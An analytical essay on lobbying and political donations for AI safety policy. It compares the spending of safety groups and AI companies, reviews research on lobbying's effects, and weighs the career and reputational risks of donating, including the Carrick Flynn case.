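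Most of the money pays for people. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that received $3 million from Coefficient Giving's 501(c)(4) arm in 2024, reported spending $230,000 on federal lobbying from July to September of that year. Its filing (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024) lists two staff lobbyists. One had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and the other had worked in the White House budget office and for a Senate committee. ARI also paid one outside firm $240,000 in 2024, or at least $20,000 a month. A $10,000 gift would have paid for about two weeks of that firm's time.

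Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, providing research, draft text and advice on tactics so that a busy office can do more on an issue it already cares about. This approach would suit AI safety groups, since few legislators have staff who understand how companies train and test AI models.

Calls from constituents have the best experimental support of any of these methods. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get calls from constituents as part of an advocacy campaign for an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Few people oppose measures against bullying, so the effect might be smaller for a bill that large companies are fighting.

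### The groups that take such gifts

The table covers six groups that people concerned about AI risk often suggest to donors. The 2024 figures for ARI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund come from copies of their tax returns on Siviq, a database of non-profits.

| Group | Legal form | Money in 2024 | Reported lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | Raised $5.2M, spent $2.6M | $1.8M–$2.8M federal, April 2024 to early 2026 |
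| CAIS Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Raised $3.6M, spent $2.4M | $501,237 in lobbying fees in 2024; $310,000–$420,000 federal in 2025 |
| Encode | 501(c)(4) | Not known | $90,000 federal over three filings, plus part of the $50,000 in Nebraska |
| Secure AI Project | 501(c)(4) | Not known | Part of the $50,000 in Nebraska |
| ControlAI | 501(c)(4) | Not known | Not known |
| PauseAI US | 501(c)(3) | Raised $288,000, spent $249,000 | Not known |

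The ranges reflect overlap in federal disclosures. An organisation's own report should already include what it pays outside firms, but those firms also report their fees, so adding all the filings together may count some money twice. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, puts ARI's total at $2.81 million and lists $980,000 in fees to three firms. If its total counts those fees twice, the true figure is about $1.8 million. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* likewise adds $110,000 for an outside firm to the group's own $310,000, and the site rates its own figure as unverifiable.

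The $310,000 also matches the figure in *Stop donating to AI safety research* for the field's biggest 501(c)(4). ARI spent far more on lobbying, averaging $1 million to $1.5 million a year, or a third to a half of what Anthropic reported for 2025. AI safety groups are therefore less outmatched in Washington than the forum post implies, although nearly all of the difference comes from ARI.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, also runs the Public First network. ARI reported no campaign activity on its 2024 return, so a donor who likes Carson's approach but wants to avoid elections could give to ARI. It depended heavily on a few funders. About 60% of its 2024 income was money that donors had promised for particular uses, and it ended the year with only about $30,000 in net assets without such restrictions. Impala, a grants database, lists $16.8 million to ARI from Coefficient's 501(c)(4) arm, under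 its former name, Open Philanthropy Action Fund. If this is right, Coefficient has spent far more on lobbying than the $3 million grant suggests, but the figure comes from a machine-written summary that is out of date on other details of ARI's finances.

Siviq's copy of the CAIS Action Fund's tax return lists four employees, including Nathan Calvin, who has since moved to Encode. Congress.wiki, which collects lobbying reports, lists one outside firm for Encode's federal work. Encode gave to Fiefia's campaign, which a charity could not legally do. The Secure AI Project does not name its donors.

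PauseAI US, which wants a halt to the development of more advanced AI, is the only group in the table to which gifts are deductible. Under the 501(h) formula, a charity that spends $249,000 a year can spend up to about $50,000 of it on lobbying, including about $12,500 on urging the public to contact legislators. The formula counts only money, so volunteers can phone Congress as often as they like. Longterm Wiki's *Pauseai Us* reports that about three-quarters of PauseAI US's spending in 2024 was on salaries.

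### What the AI companies spend

The table gives the federal lobbying spending the companies reported for July to September 2026. Google's and Microsoft's entries are the amounts they regularly spend in a quarter.

| Company | Federal lobbying in the quarter |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9M |
| Apple | $3.1M |
| Google | Over $3M |
| Nvidia | $2.15M |
| Anthropic | $2.11M |
| Microsoft | At least $2M |
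| OpenAI | $1.53M |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported Meta's total, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) repeated The Verge's figures for Apple, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia's lobbying spending has grown faster than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, from $640,000 in all of 2024 to $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also increased their spending quickly, from $360,000 and $560,000 a quarter respectively at the start of 2025 (Axios, 2025).

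*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined lobbying spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, while the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher. POGO may have added the fees of outside firms.

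The companies also have far more lobbyists. Six of them (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at least part of the time in 2025.

These totals are a poor measure of opposition to safety rules. OpenAI's lobbyists also worked on copyright, Nvidia's on quantum computing and 6G networks, and Apple's on tariffs. Anthropic lobbied for part of what safety groups want. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that its spring filing covered export controls and AI safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Most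 of it is, but Anthropic's lobbying and the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by June are large exceptions.

### Whether lobbying changes policy

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues for four years. Policy didn't change at all on about 60% of them, and a side's resources were only weakly linked to its success. One reason for the weak link is that rich and poor groups often end up as allies, so the two sides differ less in resources than individual groups do. Another is that existing law already reflects earlier victories by powerful interests, who then need only defend it.

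Most lobbying campaigns fail to change anything, but companies can still earn high average returns from lobbying. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) collected all federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008, along with the energy industry's lobbying on it. Using a model in which companies on both sides of a proposal choose how much to spend, she estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a proposal became law, but that the average return on the money was over 130%.

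Both findings can be true because the sums at stake are large. Suppose a provision is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point. On average the company gains $2.5 million from the lobbying, a 150% return, even though the lobbying almost never decides the outcome.

Studies of taxes report higher returns. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) found that, for the average company that lobbied, spending 1% more on lobbying was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower the next year. That difference is implausibly large for a 1% increase, and companies may lobby more when they already expect a tax break. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) studied a 2004 law that let multinationals bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. They calculated a return of 22,000% for 93 companies,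 or about $220 for each dollar spent on lobbying. That figure is an upper limit because it credits lobbying with the entire tax saving, and Congress might have passed the law anyway.

Campaign gifts can help a lobbyist get a meeting. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman reported an experiment in which a liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members who would attend had given to campaigns, but the group mentioned this only to a random selection of offices. The member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to attend 12.5% of the time when the request described the attendees as donors, and 2.4% of the time when it described them only as local constituents. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

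Access may not be worth much money to a company. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) compared companies whose PACs had backed the narrow winner of an election with companies whose PACs had backed the narrow loser. Chance partly decides close races, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. It found no evidence that backing the winner raised a company's share price. Individual companies could still receive favours too small to have much effect on their share prices.

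### Why a tax break is a poor guide to a safety law

A company that lobbies for a tax break can compare the tax it saves with what it spent, but donors to an AI safety group get no money back. If $1 million raises the chance of a federal audit law by half a percentage point, the gift is worth making only if the law would do at least $200 million of good. The law's value, like that of a seat in Congress, depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, which lobbying research doesn't measure.

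The half-point may also be too high. Companies can often add a tax provision to a large budget bill that Congress is going to pass anyway, and few people read the bill closely enough to object. A new duty on AI developers usually needs its own bill, which opponents can stop at any stage, and the companies it would bind have hundreds of lobbyists and a strong reason to use them. The measured returns also come from companies that chose to lobby, presumably because they had a good chance of winning something, so the average is a poor forecast for a newcomer asking for a new kind of law.

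These disadvantages disappear when safety groups are defending existing law. If the industry wants Congress to override state AI laws, it has to get a bill passed, while safety groups only have to block it. The three largest lobbying fights over AI since 2024 include examples of safety groups both defending existing law and seeking new law.

### SB 1047 in 2024

In California, a bill's sponsors include outside groups that help write and promote it. The CAIS Action Fund was a sponsor of SB 1047. Its spending rose from $139,000 in 2023 to $2.4 million in 2024, its first full year of work, including $501,237 for lobbyists and $476,914 for lawyers. Its tax return doesn't divide these sums by bill, so the group could have paid them at most about $1 million for work on SB 1047 that year.

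The technology industry responded with major lobbying campaigns, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. California's filings report each company's total lobbying spending, not its spending on each bill, so the amount opponents spent against SB 1047 is unknown.

Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024 by dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, both changes that Anthropic had requested. The bill then passed both houses despite better-funded opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

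Lobbying may have influenced Newsom's veto, but he could have reached the same decision without it. Some academics shared his published objections, and Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill. The technology industry also matters to the state's economy and tax revenue whether or not it lobbies.

The money did not lead to a law that year, but it may have helped produce one the next year, because Newsom asked a group of academics for advice after the veto and Scott Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53 and spent $200,000 on lobbying over it, according to San Francisco Public Press. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the audits and penalties and narrowed its protections for whistleblowers.

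### The federal moratorium in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the budget bill with the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This time the safety groups were defending existing law. ARI lobbied on the bill and helped organise a letter against the moratorium from 260 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, according to Longterm Wiki. Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, and from April to June it spent $910,000 on lobbying, more than double the previous quarter's total. Its filing listed the bill's AI provisions alongside other subjects.

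On the other side, reports for the same three months list $620,000 for OpenAI's commercial arm and $790,000 for Andreessen Horowitz. Neither sum is a good measure of spending on the moratorium, because OpenAI's topics also included copyright and the venture firm's included cryptocurrency. Technology companies much larger than these two also wanted a single national rule.

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill failed in December, as Dayen noted in The American Prospect. The wealthier side therefore lost twice in a year.

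The safety groups probably deserve little of the credit for removing the ban. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and campaigners for children's safety online had objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law on imitating musicians' voices, led the effort to remove it. Few senators wanted to explain a vote to cancel their own state's laws. A lobbying group can help such a coalition by collecting signatures and telling each office who else objects, but this coalition might have won without ARI.

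### The RAISE Act before signing

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. New York governors can leave a bill unsigned until the end of the year and then ask for amendments as a condition of signing, so companies had six months to persuade one person, the governor.

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state that year. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", such as recruiting local people and organising online petitions. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the bill, which appeared more than 6 million times, and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, which received about 2 million views. Some of the Facebook advertisements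 gave readers a ready-made letter to send to the governor. At one to three cents a view, this is a cheap way to reach people, but the view counts don't show how many of them sent the letter.

Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill.

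Supporters had both public opinion and money on their side. Polls put support for the bill at 84%, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received favoured it. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reports that Alex Bores helped host an event on 3 October that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests. Hochul later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, who had given to Leading the Future's network, and the head of Tech:NYC, a trade group that had lobbied against the bill.

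*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) reported on 11 December that Hochul's draft replaced the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53. In the following days, the sponsors won back a few stronger provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the agreement as a step away from a patchwork of state rules.

One easily missed change concerned the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The original bill required a company to report any such theft, but the new text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A last-minute amendment had made the same change to California's SB 53, and New York copied it. Lobbying in California may therefore have weakened New York's law at no further cost.

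Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill with Bores, said he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He also said that Hochul's office insisted on the Californian approach and that he could not persuade it otherwise. Hochul may have responded to the lobbyists and donors, or she may have thought that two large states should have one rule. Newsom had signed SB 53 ten weeks before her draft, which gave her a finished text and a good argument for using it. President Trump was also threatening states whose AI laws went further than his administration liked, and he signed his executive order on the day her draft became public.

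The reported sums don't show which of these explanations is right. The American Innovators Network spent a few hundred thousand dollars and got most of what it wanted, but a governor who already preferred California's law would have given it the same result without the spending. Supporters of the bill raised about $250,000 for Hochul in one evening and did not get the bill they had asked her to sign.

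## What a political gift can cost the donor, the candidate and the cause

A political gift can later keep the donor out of a government job. When Eric Neyman asked readers to support Alex Bores in October 2025, he told them to think about their careers first, because anyone can look up a gift to a federal candidate. A gift can also give the candidate's rivals something to attack. If most gifts come from one party's supporters or one company's staff, legislators may come to see AI safety as that party's or company's project.

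### Political screening in federal jobs

President Trump has about 4,000 political jobs to fill, and a White House official told Bloomberg that applicants must pass a background check covering their political gifts and online presence (republished in Fortune, 2025). People familiar with the process said an applicant with a red flag could get through only if a senior official vouched for them.

Presidents may generally consider politics when choosing people for policy-making jobs, but not for other federal jobs. The Labor Department seems to have ignored this distinction when it hired legal interns. According to Popular Information's *The "meritocracy" exposed*, a law school told its students that the department's interviewer would ask whether they had voted for Trump.

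Political screening has also reached some career staff, even though federal law protects them from it. In January 2025, Trump officials questioned career employees at the National Security Council about their votes, political contributions and social media posts, according to *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks* (2025), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. During a review, they also sent home about 160 specialists on loan from other agencies. A White House spokesman said that no private company would hire someone who wasn't "mission focused" and that the government should be no different.

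The most serious allegation is in an October 2026 Washington Sun report that top State Department officials had indicated that a gift to any Democrat would disqualify diplomats from mid-level and senior posts. The Sun spoke to six current and former officials, three of whom had talked to employees who were asked about their politics, according to The New Republic's *State Department Unveils Plan to Only Promote Trump Supporters*. The department called the allegation an "absurd premise", according to Hindustan Times' *US State Department rejects report of foreign service officers' loyalty to Trump*. The diplomats' union has since heard from several people who were asked political questions, but it could not confirm that politics had decided any assignment, according to an opinion article, Los Angeles Times' *Trump's political loyalty tests aren't just wrong, they're illegal* (2026). If the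 allegation is true, the practice breaks the Foreign Service Act of 1980, but the law helps only rejected diplomats who can prove why they lost the post.

Jared Isaacman is the best-known person whose political gifts became an issue. On 31 May 2025 Trump withdrew his nomination to run NASA, saying he had discovered that Isaacman had given to Democrats. Isaacman had given to both parties and said he had disclosed the gifts before his nomination, according to CBS News' *Trump re-nominates billionaire Jared Isaacman to run NASA after previously sidelining him*. Trump had also just fallen out with Elon Musk, Isaacman's ally, so the gifts may have been a pretext. Trump renominated him that November, and the Senate confirmed him. SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Confirmed as 15th NASA Administrator* reported that a senator asked him at his hearing whether he had given $2 million to Trump's super PAC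 in the meantime, and that he replied it should be no surprise that he was a Republican. Few AI researchers could afford a gift that large to repair their standing.

The case closest to AI safety involved no known political gift. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the government's centre for testing AI models, then replaced him within days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If working at Anthropic is already enough to rule someone out, giving to a Democrat does little further harm to Anthropic staff's chances of being appointed by this administration.

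More than 70,000 federal job postings asked applicants how they would advance the president's priorities, until a judge blocked the question in September 2026. He let agencies use the answers they already had, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*. The administration says it did not formally score the essays. FedScoop's *OPM ‘loyalty question’ pushes potential agency applicants away, court documents show* describes an employee with software experience who wanted several IT jobs but didn't apply for any of them because of the question.

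None of these reports describes the government turning down an AI researcher over a donation. The White House has confirmed that it reviews the donations of applicants for political jobs, and the Associated Press found that officials asked about donations at the National Security Council. It is unclear whether anyone checks the donations of career scientists applying to test AI models.

### Neyman's rule for researchers

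Neyman turned that guess into a rule that compares the good a gift does with the good a researcher might do in government. He measured both in thousandths of the good that electing Bores would do. He estimated that $7,000 given on launch day was worth about 0.7 thousandths. He roughly tripled this to 2 because he expected people who gave to Bores to give to similar candidates later, and the career harm in his comparison covers a donor's whole record of gifts.

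On the other side, he assumed a 50% chance that the administration in power when a researcher applies will discriminate based on donations. If it does, he thought, technical researchers would be rejected because of their gifts 20% of the time and policy researchers 40% of the time. In the other cases, the government would overlook the gifts or reject the person for another reason. The overall chance of being rejected over gifts is therefore 10% for technical researchers and 20% for policy researchers.

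Let *p* be the chance that someone will seek a federal job, and *r* the good they would do in that job as a share of the good that electing Bores would do. A technical researcher should give if 10% × *p* × *r* is less than 0.2%, or equivalently if *p* × *r* is below 2%. For a policy researcher, the limit on *p* × *r* is 1%.

| | Technical researcher | Policy researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeking a federal job (*p*) | 10% | 50% |
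| Good done there, relative to electing Bores (*r*) | 3% | 3% |
| *p* × *r* | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Neyman's limit | 2% | 1% |
| Expected good from giving | 2 thousandths | 2 thousandths |
| Expected good lost | 0.3 thousandths | 3 thousandths |
| Result | Give | Don't give |

The technical researcher's numbers are at the top of the range that Neyman considered typical. The policy researcher's numbers are illustrative, because Neyman gave none for that case and said only that the choice would often be close. If the policy researcher had a 30% chance of seeking a job instead of 50%, the result would fall just below the limit.

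The result also depends on when and how often someone gives. Neyman estimated in April 2026 that giving $3,500 at that point would do only about one ten-thousandth as much good as electing Bores. For someone who gave only then, the limit would drop to about 0.1%, and even the technical researcher in the table should have kept the money. The rule also leaves out the donor's personal loss from not getting a job they wanted.

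Small gifts are a worse choice than large ones because the benefit shrinks with the size of the gift, while the harm to the donor's career may not. A $250 gift does one twenty-eighth as much good as a $7,000 gift, but someone screening applicants would still find a gift to a Democrat. The technical researcher's limit falls from 2% to about 0.07%, below the 0.3% in the table. Neyman therefore told AI safety researchers with no recent gifts to Democrats to give a lot or nothing. He thought those who already had such gifts on record had already taken on most of the career harm. This reasoning is weaker if officials would overlook a $250 gift but not a $7,000 one.

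### Whether the fear is exaggerated

One reader of Neyman's post replied that people who worry about effective giving are far too nervous about this. He argued that hardly anyone looks up a colleague's donations, and that a donor who is asked can say Bores was one of the few politicians who took AI risk seriously. He added that people forgive, citing JD Vance, who once called Trump an idiot and still became his vice president.

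He is probably right about most private employers. But another reader pointed out that Neyman was writing about the federal government, which does check when it fills political jobs. Vance's career also shows that Trump forgives people who come over to his side, though a donor may not want to switch sides.

Critics can also use donor records against a whole workforce. *America's State Department Was Seized by One Political Party*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, used FEC data to calculate that 93% of State Department employees' political gifts in 2019–20 went to Democrats. It presented this as evidence of "rampant politicization" that Congress should address. The legal limits on using donor records don't cover this kind of analysis. Anyone could do the same for a government AI office, and each new gift from its staff to a Democrat would make the figure more lopsided.

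Permanent residents may legally give, but some told Neyman they feared that a gift could hurt their chances of becoming citizens. He thought the government was far from systematically denying citizenship over donations, and put the chance that gifts to Democrats would keep someone from becoming a citizen at 1–2%. He added that the United States would probably look much more like a dictatorship if that happened. Even so, by his figures, a permanent resident who gave $7,000 on launch day was at least 14 times as likely to lose the chance of citizenship as to decide the election.

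### Attacks on a candidate's donors

In the 2026 races, opponents and critics mostly attacked billionaires and companies, and focused less on individual employees. Bores's rivals tied him to Chris Larsen's cryptocurrency fortune, Valerie Foushee's critics objected to help from a super PAC they associated with Anthropic, and Connie Chan mocked Saikat Chakrabarti for spending his own millions.

Voters' response is hard to measure. Bores lost by about four points, close enough for the attacks on his donors to have mattered, but Lasher had much stronger local endorsements. Foushee won narrowly. Scott Wiener took about $293,000 from Anthropic and OpenAI employees and won comfortably, but his city is the centre of the AI industry, and voters there may be unusually relaxed about such donors. Many voters in Guardrails Alliance's Midwestern poll objected to AI super PACs, and they may not care whether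 a super PAC wants more regulation or less.

One individual's gift probably does the candidate little harm. By the end of June, 45 Anthropic employees had given to Bores. A rival could have made the same accusation with 44 names, so the last gift added almost nothing to the attack, while the campaign could spend the full amount. A single very large donor poses a more serious risk, as Carrick Flynn's supporters learned in 2022.

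### Protect Our Future and Carrick Flynn

Protect Our Future was a super PAC that said it wanted to elect people who would prevent pandemics. Nearly all of its $28 million came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The super PAC supported 27 candidates in 2022, all in Democratic primaries, and spent about $10 million on Flynn.

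Flynn, a researcher who had co-founded the AI governance centre GovAI, ran for an open House seat in Oregon's 6th district, mainly on preventing pandemics. He had grown up in the area but moved back only in 2020, and he had voted in two of the previous 30 elections. Television viewers in the district sometimes saw three advertisements for him in an hour. Many effective altruists also gave directly to his campaign, often the legal maximum of $5,800. He came second of nine candidates, losing heavily to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, although he had far more outside money.

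A local Democratic organiser wrote afterwards that voters never learned who Flynn was. His website claimed that he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked her what he had actually done. She found fewer than ten gifts to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. She criticised Protect Our Future for running negative advertisements when he seemed to be losing, and called the advertisements clearly false. She thought his supporters would have done more for pandemic prevention by spending the same money to win Salinas's support for it.

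One of Flynn's donors drew more hopeful lessons. He thought Flynn could have won with local political experience and stronger ties to the district. He also estimated that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of getting into Congress if they worked at it. That seems much too optimistic, since he also stressed how much the lack of local allies had hurt Flynn, and building such relationships takes years.

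The donor thought supporters had become less careful as the vote approached and they grew attached to their side. They argued, for example, that the race would be very close because a prediction market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each. But a market can also stand at 50% when nobody knows who is ahead, and a gift is worth much less if the eventual margin is likely to be wide. Anyone who estimates the value of a gift to a candidate they admire can make the same mistake.

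He also noticed that opponents and local journalists attacked Flynn's link to cryptocurrency but almost ignored effective altruism, even though Flynn was a vegan who had worked on aid projects abroad and co-written a paper on superintelligent AI. Effective altruism has since become a more familiar target. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wrote that the safety of American troops mattered more than Anthropic's "defective altruism", according to Fox News' *Anthropic's Democratic ties under fire as Trump admin severs Pentagon contracts*.

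FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some politicians gave away money they had received from him. An effective altruist who investigated Protect Our Future then reported that 16 of its 27 candidates had favoured cryptocurrency or held committee seats useful to the industry. The super PAC had denied serving Bankman-Fried's business interests. The figure of 16 is weak evidence, partly because the researcher did not check how many other members of Congress fitted the same description. He also accepted a reader's correction about one candidate. Another reader found stronger evidence of an overlap. Eight of the 14 candidates a cryptocurrency super PAC had spent money on were also on Protect Our Future's list.

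One commenter argued that the motive hardly mattered. Even if Protect Our Future had chosen its candidates only for their views on pandemics, they would all know who had paid for their advertisements and would feel indebted to him when a bill affected his company. The commenter concluded that effective altruists should not have a super PAC linked to their movement unless it was properly separated from any very large donor.

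This concern also applies to the Public First network, although its money comes from more people. Its largest named donors work at Anthropic, and politicians who benefit can look them up. Some of the candidates are also the same. Protect Our Future backed Foushee in 2022, and Public First's Jobs and Democracy backed her in 2026. Protect Our Future also backed Jared Moskowitz of Florida, whom Leading the Future supported in 2026.

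### The charge that safety giving is partisan

Conservative critics say AI safety is a Democratic cause, and they can point to the three candidates Anthropic's staff supported most visibly, Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who are all Democrats. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Fox News described the Democratic background of Anthropic's new head of public policy, who had worked in the Obama White House and had once posted "#DumpTrump". The dispute began because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not because of donations, but its staff's politics gave the company's opponents another argument.

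Public First tries to avoid this problem by having separate super PACs for the two parties. By late October 2026, according to Citation Needed, 67% of the network's $23.3 million in independent expenditures had supported Democrats and 28% had supported Republicans. Excluding the $13.2 million spent on Bores, the network had spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. It had spent nothing opposing Democrats and $838,300 opposing Republicans, most of it in a Florida race where it was supporting another Republican.

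The network's spending is therefore good evidence against the charge that it exists to elect Democrats, though it later also spent money against a Republican incumbent in Colorado. It is weaker evidence about AI safety donors as a whole, because most of the hard money from Anthropic's staff goes to Democrats. Those personal gifts may reflect views on many subjects besides AI, but a Republican senator who looks up the people behind a bill's supporters will see the gifts and not the reasons for them. This matters because an AI law will need some Republican votes in the Senate.

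Some people on the left make the opposite complaint. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, says the main AI safety organisations are comfortable with AI companies and are "spending a lot of dollars to go after us", meaning people who want to pause AI development. Jobs and Democracy's support for Foushee against a progressive rival fits his description.

### The charge that it serves Anthropic

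Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, made a version of this argument about proposals to restrict Chinese models, calling Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly" that is trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extends the suspicion to organisations backed by the company's allies that warn about AI's dangers.

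The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic wrote that California's SB 53 would require little change from it, so the law burdens it less than it would a large rival with weaker safety practices. The company also lobbies for export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors. The employees who give to Public First generally have a financial stake in the company's success.

But the frontier safety laws are poorly suited to shutting out small competitors, because small companies are exempt from the heaviest duties. Anthropic has to obey the laws too. Its self-interest worked in the other direction when it asked legislators to weaken SB 1047. If Anthropic's commercial interests do distort the safety movement's politics, they are more likely to make laws too mild.

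Donors who worry that Public First serves Anthropic's interests can watch what it does when those interests conflict with safety. Mandatory outside audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models, both missing from the final state laws, would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals. If Public First's network pressed Congress to adopt them over Anthropic's objections, the network's critics would have a much weaker case.
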